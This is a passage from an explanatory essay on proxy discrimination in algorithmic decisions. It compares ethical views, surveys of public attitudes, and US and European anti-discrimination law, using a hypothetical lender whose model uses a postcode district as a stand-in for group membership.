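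Individuals who lose out have a different complaint. Kassam and Marino support a proposal by the legal scholar Aziz Huq to set a higher risk threshold for Black suspects than for white ones, because harsh treatment by the criminal justice system does more damage to Black communities. A court might then detain a white defendant and release a Black defendant with the same estimated risk. They report Hellman's objection that we can't generally make up for unfairness to some members of a group by benefiting others. They respond that fairness may not be the central value in opposing racism. This position is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the white defendant in particular should bear the burden.

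### Five features compared

| Feature and decision | Prediction | Mechanism | Responsibility | Compounding injustice | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history, for a loan | Acceptable | Acceptable as a record of handling debt | Depends on why the person missed payments | Reason against if discrimination lowered the person's income | Against if refusals keep a poorer group poor |
| Postcode, for a loan | Acceptable, even as a stand-in for race | Only for the effect of the place itself | Mostly unacceptable | Reason against if exclusion made the area poor | Usually against |
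| Criminal record, for bail | Acceptable if it reflects offending, not policing | Acceptable if past conduct bears on present risk | Acceptable for offences the person chose to commit | Reason against if injustice led to the offences | Against if detention deepens group disadvantage |
| Employment gap, for a job | Acceptable if it predicts performance | Only if skills have faded | Depends on whether the person chose it | Reason against if discrimination caused it | Against if it mainly excludes women |
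| School attended, for a job | Acceptable | Only for what the school taught | Weak, since parents often choose and pay | Reason against if the school was unjustly underfunded | Against if it favours people who are already advantaged |

The views are closest to agreement in accepting a credit history that shows an applicant recently failed to repay loans they could afford. Inaccurate records, such as arrest figures that overstate one group's offending because police watch it more closely, are objectionable under every view. If past exclusion left group B poorer, only the predictive view supports the district's extra 0.06, and the dispute is then about the remaining 0.05.

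Much of that dispute is about whether fairness depends on the decision-maker's reasons or on the resulting distribution. People who care about reasons can accept unequal lending if every reason behind it was sound, and can object to a bad reason even if it doesn't change the gap in lending. People who care about distribution can do the opposite. Hellman is in the first group, despite her interest in history, because she thinks it matters what the lender takes as its reason.

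People also disagree about who should bear the cost of past injustice. If the lender charged everyone for the average default rate of 0.125, borrowers in D would pay 5.5 less for every hundred lent, and borrowers elsewhere would pay 5.5 more. A fifth of the people paying more would belong to group B. The lender could instead accept lower profits, or the government could guarantee loans in D.

Hellman suggests that life insurers could spread the cost of covering abuse victims across all their customers. Competitors could undercut an insurer that did this alone, as with neutralising, so she thinks a law may be necessary. She cites a 2015 count of 42 US states that had banned at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

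Eidelson points out that an employer whose only aim was to help the worst-off might do better to keep its usual hiring criteria and give the worst-off the money this saved, because they rarely have the borderline qualifications that a change in criteria would reward. So someone could agree that residents of D shouldn't bear the burden of its history and still deny that the lender should.

### What people accept

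Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 576 Americans whether it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information that COMPAS, the US risk score, uses in deciding whether to release someone on bail. The table shows five results for 196 respondents from an online work platform. A sample closer to the US population ranked the features similarly but agreed less.

| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
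|---|---|---|
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Stability of employment and living situation | 62% | 29% |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

Respondents also rated each feature on eight properties: reliability, relevance, privacy, whether people can choose it, whether it causes the outcome, whether using it creates a vicious cycle, whether using it harms protected groups, and whether belonging to such a group causes it. A simple model based on these ratings correctly predicted 88% of respondents' verdicts on whether a feature was fair, while always guessing "fair" would have been right 57% of the time. The two properties related to protected groups were not statistically significant in the model. In a pilot survey, people mentioned relevance in 74% of their explanations.

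Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people weigh the properties in much the same way but disagree about the facts, especially about what causes what. They suggest that extensive data might settle these factual disagreements, but that may be too optimistic. Someone who already thinks it unfair to use school grades may call them irrelevant for that reason, and Hu's work on causal graphs suggests that some causal claims about race depend on moral views.

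Other surveys give more reason to doubt that predictive power is enough to justify using a feature. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat (2021) asked 1,095 US adults about data that car insurers and lenders might use, and told them that the companies' analyses had found each type predictive. Respondents still distinguished strongly between the types. They explained these distinctions by whether the data had a logical connection to the outcome, and whether a category grouped together people who deserved different treatment. Kiviat had earlier found that policymakers worried about credit scores for a similar reason, because a low score doesn't distinguish irresponsible people from unlucky ones.

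The results don't fit a simple rule about responsibility either. Kiviat's respondents sometimes rated data about apparently free choices no more favourably than race or sex. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of such research, reports that people considered race and political affiliation less fair to use than age and health, although political affiliation is the most voluntary of the four.

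Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues surveyed 999 people in the Netherlands. Respondents thought almost all the modern insurance practices described to them were unfair. They were more favourable if customers could influence the premium, and less favourable if a characteristic seemed illogical or if poor people ended up paying more. So people seem to care about effects on inequality, at least when asked about them directly.

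Single percentages from such surveys need to be read with caution. Fairer Finance's *Insurance industry's data-driven pricing model faces public backlash* reports that 54% of UK consumers think it unfair to charge people more for car insurance because of a low credit score. In the US, *Public Perceptions Regarding the Fairness of Insurance Rating Factors* reports that majorities considered all 19 home insurance factors and 11 of 14 car insurance factors fair. The two surveys differ in country and in the questions used, and Kiviat notes that industry or advocacy groups often fund surveys on these subjects.

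Even a careful survey can't show that a common opinion is correct. Kiviat mentions that employers could once defend paying married men more by saying they had families to support. Most people surveyed at the time might have called this fair. Surveys are better evidence of which practices people will accept and which reasons persuade them, and a bank or regulator has good reason to want to know both.

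People disagree most when an algorithm explicitly favours one group. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people, one about hiring and one about bail. Participants across political and demographic groups approved of algorithms that treated everyone alike and condemned ones that favoured historically privileged groups.

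Participants disagreed about algorithms that favoured historically marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated these as highly as algorithms that treated groups equally, while conservatives rated them as badly as algorithms that favoured the privileged. In bail decisions, the same split appeared between racial minorities and the dominant racial group. Lima and colleagues attribute this partly to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. Reading that past decisions had been unjust didn't change participants' opinions of these algorithms, but the text was only two paragraphs long and didn't name any particular group.

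## Where does the law draw the line?

Neither US nor European law has a general list of correlated features that a decision-maker may use. Courts usually ask why the decision-maker used the feature. If the reason was innocent, they may also ask whether the feature's unequal effects are justified. Since 2025, US federal agencies have largely stopped asking the second question, but European courts and several US states still ask it.

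### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

The US doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the case about a high school diploma requirement and an intelligence test. The Supreme Court was interpreting Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that this did not make requirements unrelated to job performance lawful.

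In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made such claims harder to win. The workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery were mostly non-white in the canning jobs and mostly white in the others. The Court held that these figures were not enough, and that workers must identify the particular practice that causes a disparity. It also left them to persuade the court that the practice lacked a business justification. Congress moved that burden to employers in 1991 and wrote disparate impact into Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is hostile to the doctrine, sets out the steps that resulted:

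1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would reduce the disparity.

For the first step, federal agencies have used a rule of thumb from their 1978 guidelines on employee selection. A practice has an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. The lender in the example accepts 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a ratio of one quarter. An employer with those figures would fail this test.

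For the second step, the lender could point out that its predictions would be less accurate without the district.

The third step is a closer call. The neutralised model narrows the gap in scores, which would help a claimant who complained about interest rates but not one who complained about refusals, because it accepts the same people as the blind model. It is also somewhat less accurate. The Office of Legal Counsel requires an alternative to be "equally effective", a phrase it adds in square brackets when quoting the statute. The National Women's Law Center (2026), which opposes the opinion, asks only whether the alternative would meet the employer's needs. The neutralised model would probably fail the first test but might pass the second.

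### When a proxy counts as disparate treatment

A disparate treatment claim depends on the decision-maker's reasons. Under *Feeney*, legislators' knowledge that their law would harm women isn't enough to support such a claim. Weerts and colleagues report that most scholars therefore expect that a US developer can avoid disparate treatment by leaving out the sensitive attribute, unless someone picks features to disadvantage a group.

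A lender that drew its district boundaries around the homes of group B could still be liable. Courts look for this kind of pretext in circumstantial evidence, such as a policy's history or an unexplained departure from normal procedure, but the blind lender's developers have no hidden motive.

The same rule applies to people who want to help a disadvantaged group. In July 2025 the Justice Department warned federally funded organisations that a neutral criterion is an unlawful proxy if they choose it to favour a group. One example was recruiting in particular areas because of their racial make-up. The Office of Legal Counsel likewise argues that a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. It relies partly on a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case, and dissents are not binding.

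This puts a lender that finds a proxy and adjusts its model in an awkward position, because the adjustment shows that it was thinking about race, whereas a lender that never checks has shown no racial purpose. The lender could reply that neutralising the district stops the model from guessing applicants' race and doesn't aim at any particular racial balance. That is a good reply, but it is harder to make for a firm that searches many models for the one with the smallest gap between groups. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion has made it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

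### The federal retreat

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. It set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew parts of its regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds.

The most important change for lenders is a final rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued on 22 April 2026. Under the rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, does not authorise disparate-impact liability, according to *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, a summary by the law firm Bradley. The rule takes effect on 21 July (PolicyRisk, 2026).

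The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that also enforces the Act, followed on 7 August. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the agency announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims in any context but would continue to bring disparate-treatment claims against lenders. It also abandoned the theory that discrimination can be an "unfair" trade practice even where no specific discrimination law applies. It had first used that theory against a car dealer in October 2022. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* lists the federal housing department among the other agencies that have rejected disparate impact or stepped back from it.

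In employment, the turning point was the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had requested. The Office concluded that the commission's guidelines were unconstitutional because they made employers liable for unequal effects regardless of their likely intent. It reinterpreted each of the three steps:

- **Disparity.** Workers must show that the practice itself caused the disparity, not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
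- **Business necessity.** A practice needs only to be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and courts should presume that it is related to the job.
- **Alternatives.** Workers need specific evidence of an available alternative that is equally effective and has less unequal effects.

The Justice Department said employers could now use screening tools such as aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores without fear of liability for unequal results alone. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has removed references to the 1978 guidelines from its hiring regulations. The employment commission approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines in December 2026, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The commission has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidance on arrest and conviction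 records, according to Law360's *EEOC Set To Revoke Guidance On Workers' Criminal History*.

None of this repeals a statute. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that disparate impact is still written into Title VII, and that neither the president nor an agency can remove it. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the June opinion binds only the employment commission. Workers can still sue their employers, and judges don't have to accept the Office's reading.

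The Fair Housing Act also separately covers home loans. In 2015 the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. A borrower has to show that a specific policy causes the disparity, and the Court warned against treating every statistical gap as a violation.

Much enforcement now depends on private claimants, who have less access to evidence than a federal agency does. Audits of real systems have often failed to establish proxy use because the company held the model or the outcome records. Federal data may also become scarcer. The law firm Seyfarth describes a proposal that would end the government's most comprehensive source of demographic information about US workforces.

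### Is disparate impact a good test?

The law professor Gail Heriot argues that disparate impact liability makes almost everything presumptively illegal, because nearly every job requirement excludes more people from one race, sex, religion or national origin than from another. As the FTC recounts, Heriot has promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who can name a job qualification that made a difference in a real case and had no such effect, and she says she has not yet had to pay. If every employer is open to a claim, officials can choose whom to pursue, possibly for political reasons.

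The FTC adds that a firm can most safely avoid liability by balancing its results by race, which is itself discrimination. The usual example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The FTC also objects to estimating people's race from their surnames and addresses, because investigators then infer discrimination from a disparity that they also had to infer.

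Fourteen state attorneys general argue the opposite in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (September 2026). They stress that liability applies only to unjustified effects, where a practice is unnecessary or a less harmful option exists. In their view, examining effects can expose disguised discrimination and unconscious prejudice, and removing needless barriers benefits everyone rather than setting one group against another.

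Heriot is right about the first step. Almost every feature can act as a proxy to some degree, so a disparity alone is weak evidence that a practice is wrong. But this counts against the whole doctrine only if the second and third steps fail to protect reasonable practices. Critics say they do, because "business necessity" is so unclear that cautious employers act as if the defence did not exist. Clarifying the defence would answer that complaint without abolishing the doctrine.

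The Office of Legal Counsel's version is clearer, but under it the doctrine may prohibit very little. Duke Power believed its requirements would generally improve its workforce, which sounds like a rational business purpose. Fewer Black workers had diplomas partly because of segregated schools, an outside factor the company did not control. A court that applied the Office's tests strictly might have decided *Griggs* in Duke Power's favor.

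The Office also treats disparate impact mainly as a way to detect intentional discrimination. This covers an employer who hides a motive behind a neutral rule, but not a model like the blind lender's, which uses the district as a stand-in for the group without anyone intending it. If the law prohibits only intentional discrimination, most proxy use by models is lawful, however large its effects.

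The complaint about racial balancing is stronger against some remedies than others. A firm is balancing by race if it lowers the scores of arbitrarily chosen members of a group until the averages match. But if it drops a diploma requirement because the job doesn't need one, it is removing an unnecessary barrier, even if fear of lawsuits prompted the review.

Estimates of race do contain errors, but these are a problem with the data and don't count against measuring effects. They also don't affect mortgages, because lenders record applicants' race.

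### Rules in the states

Several states have written proxies into their rules. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes in decisions such as hiring and promotion. It also forbids them to use artificial intelligence that has a discriminatory effect. But the law doesn't define "proxy". If the word requires intention, the zip code ban adds little to existing law, but if correlation is enough, the ban could cover an employer that prefers applicants who live nearby. The National Women's Law Center lists limits on commuting distance, credit checks and AI résumé reviews among the screens that can block qualified workers.

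California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one. Correlation alone is enough, so the definition covers a great many features. The regulations prohibit using a proxy or an automated system only if it discriminates, and employers keep their usual defences. A court can also consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, how good the test was and what the employer did about the results. This gives employers in California a reason to look for proxies, while federal policy is making some of them wary of doing so.

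Colorado and New York have focused on insurance. A 2021 Colorado law covers insurers' use of outside consumer data, such as credit scores or purchasing habits, and models built on such data. Under the law, an insurer discriminates unfairly if the data correlate with a protected attribute and their use produces a disproportionately negative outcome that exceeds the data's reasonable correlation with the insurer's losses and costs.

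It is unclear how this would apply to a model like the blind lender's. The default rate is 0.11 higher among residents of D than among other people, so the model's weight matches the district's overall correlation with losses. Among people of the same group, the difference is only 0.05. An insurer using such a model would pass if the law refers to the overall difference, but might fail if it refers to the difference within groups.

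New York's financial regulator issued guidance in July 2024 that resembles the three steps of a disparate impact claim. It says insurers should check whether their models and outside data have disproportionate effects on protected groups. If so, they should have a legitimate explanation and look for a less discriminatory alternative. The regulator expects insurers to look for that alternative themselves, while in a Title VII case the worker has to find it.

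The state rules above govern employers and insurers, but states can also act against lenders. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. She alleged that its model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate of their college. Like the district, a college's default rate describes the people around an applicant.

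### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European law separates direct from indirect discrimination, much as US law separates disparate treatment from disparate impact. It excuses indirect discrimination if the neutral rule behind it has an *objective justification*, meaning it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a ride-hailing company whose facial recognition system makes more errors for some groups. The company might argue that no other system could keep passengers safe.

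Claimants don't have to explain why a rule disadvantages their group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and minority civil servants passed a promotion test less often than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that they could still claim indirect discrimination. Statistics are therefore important evidence in such cases, and Wachter and colleagues designed their conditional measure to provide it.

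Direct discrimination is harder to defend. The decision-maker can't justify it except in a few cases, such as some uses of age. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against using sex to set insurance premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims.

Direct discrimination also covers more than its US counterpart, because it doesn't require intention. Courts have found it where a rule never mentions the protected characteristic but relies on something inseparable from it. Weerts and colleagues discuss these cases:

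| Case | What the decision-maker used | Was it direct discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| *Dekker* (EU, 1990) | Pregnancy | Yes, by sex |
| *James v Eastleigh* (UK, 1990) | State retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men | Yes, by sex |
| *Maruko* (EU, 2008) | Marriage, where same-sex couples could not marry | Yes, by sexual orientation |
| *Jyske Finans* (EU, 2017) | Country of birth | No, not by ethnic origin |
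| *WABE* (EU, 2021) | A ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs at work | No |
| *WABE* (EU, 2021) | A ban on large, conspicuous signs only | Potentially, by religion |

In the UK case, a swimming pool let people in free once they reached retirement age, so men aged 60 to 64 paid and women that age did not. UK judges have since required an "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone the rule harms must belong to the protected group, though it need not harm the whole group. The EU court was less strict in *WABE*, where a ban on large signs could also affect people who wear them for political reasons. It was influenced by some religions' requirement to wear visible items such as head coverings.

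In *Jyske Finans*, a Danish car finance company asked a customer for extra identification because he was born outside the EU and its close trading partners. The court reasoned that a country can contain several ethnic groups, so one can't presume a person's ethnicity from their birthplace. It rejected the claims of both direct and indirect discrimination.

Another European case is even closer to the lending example. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres up, out of customers' reach, in a mostly Roma district, but at normal height elsewhere. The company said this prevented tampering. The EU court held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin. Otherwise it could be indirect discrimination, which the company would have to justify. The claimant, a shopkeeper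 in the district, was not Roma, but the court let her rely on the law. By the same reasoning, a member of A who lives in D might be able to complain about a policy aimed at B.

### Can a model discriminate directly by proxy?

Weerts and colleagues argue that some models discriminate directly even when the protected characteristic isn't an input. They propose that this happens when a model meets two conditions, proxy capacity and proxy use. A model has proxy capacity if it uses a feature, or a combination of features, with an "inextricable link" to the characteristic. Proxy use means that this feature significantly influences the decision and leads to worse treatment. The feature need not be the main cause, and a lower score could count as worse treatment. If both conditions hold, the decision-maker generally can't defend the model by showing that it is accurate.

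On one view, using a proxy is direct discrimination only if the proxy's link to the protected characteristic is deterministic rather than statistical. Courts often ask whether the rule would have applied to the claimant *but for* the characteristic. For example, if a pool is free for people over the state pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men, a man aged 62 would have got in free but for his sex. For indirect discrimination, a statistical association is enough.

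Weerts and colleagues' analysis of the Adult census data shows how demanding this is. Of the 19,716 people listed as husbands, all but one are male, and the word itself refers to men. They conclude that being a husband is almost certainly inextricably linked to sex. All 23 people born in Laos belong to the census group for Asians and Pacific Islanders, which is an even closer match. But 23 is a small number, and it isn't clear that these people would have been born elsewhere had their race been different. After *Jyske Finans*, a court would be unlikely to accept the link between birthplace and race.

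A combination of features can also qualify, as in the former boys' school example, and so could location data. Some advertising systems can place a phone to within a metre, close enough to tell the men's toilets from the women's in the same building. If men and women respond differently to an advertisement, a system that maximises clicks could learn to use this location data.

The argument has limits, several of which Weerts and colleagues acknowledge. One is that it covers few of the proxies that models use. The district in the lending example fails the UK test because a fifth of its residents belong to A. It would fail even if only one resident did. It seems arbitrary that one person's address could determine whether a lender has to justify its model or can't use it at all. A looser test would avoid this, but it would reclassify many cases of indirect discrimination as direct discrimination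 and remove the lender's chance to justify them.

**The "but for" question can cover too many cases.** Suppose a women-only gym dismisses an employee for stealing from a bag in the changing room. She wouldn't have been in the room but for her sex, yet she lost her job because she stole. UK courts therefore ask why the person was treated that way, and regard some causes as mere background.

In the lending example, the answer to this question differs between residents. If group membership affects where people live, at least 60 of every 80 members of B in district D would live elsewhere if they had belonged to A, because only 20% of A lives there. Those residents could say they would have got a better score but for their group, but the data don't show which residents they are.

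**A search for complex proxies can produce false alarms.** Developers who test thousands of combinations of features will find some that match a group perfectly by chance, especially in small subgroups. Weerts and colleagues recommend their tests for finding warning signs, but caution against using them to certify that a model is free of discrimination. The tests also don't cover another kind of direct discrimination, in which a person's conscious or unconscious attitudes affect a decision. Courts have no clear way to apply that idea to a model.

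All of these tests need data on protected characteristics, and European privacy law restricts the use of some of that data. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems, including most that assess creditworthiness, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems.

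### What a lender that uses postcodes must show

| Type of claim | What the applicant must show | What the lender must show |
|---|---|---|
| US, disparate treatment | The lender chose postcodes because of their link to a protected group | A genuine reason unrelated to the group |
| US, disparate impact in home loans | Using postcodes causes a disparity, and a less discriminatory alternative exists if the lender justifies the practice | The practice serves a legitimate business interest |
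| US, disparate impact in other loans | Federal regulators no longer recognise the claim, though state law may | Depends on the state |
| EU and UK, direct discrimination | The postcode is inseparable from the group, or the lender chose it because of the group | Generally no justification is possible |
| EU and UK, indirect discrimination | Using postcodes puts the group at a particular disadvantage | Postcodes are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim |

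The blind lender would probably defeat a claim of disparate treatment or direct discrimination, since its developers did not want to exclude group B and the district contains members of both groups. A car loan applicant in the US might then have no claim left unless state law offered one, but a mortgage applicant could still challenge the lender by proposing a better model.

In Europe, the lender would have to justify the practice. Predicting default is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be about whether the district's full weight is necessary. Guidelines the European Commission issued after *Test-Achats* let insurers keep using a factor that correlates with sex, such as a car's engine size, if it is a true risk factor in its own right. If courts took the same approach to race in lending, the lender could defend the district's own 0.05, but would have much more trouble defending the 0.06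 that comes from guessing the group. But to separate the two, someone would need to know each past borrower's group.
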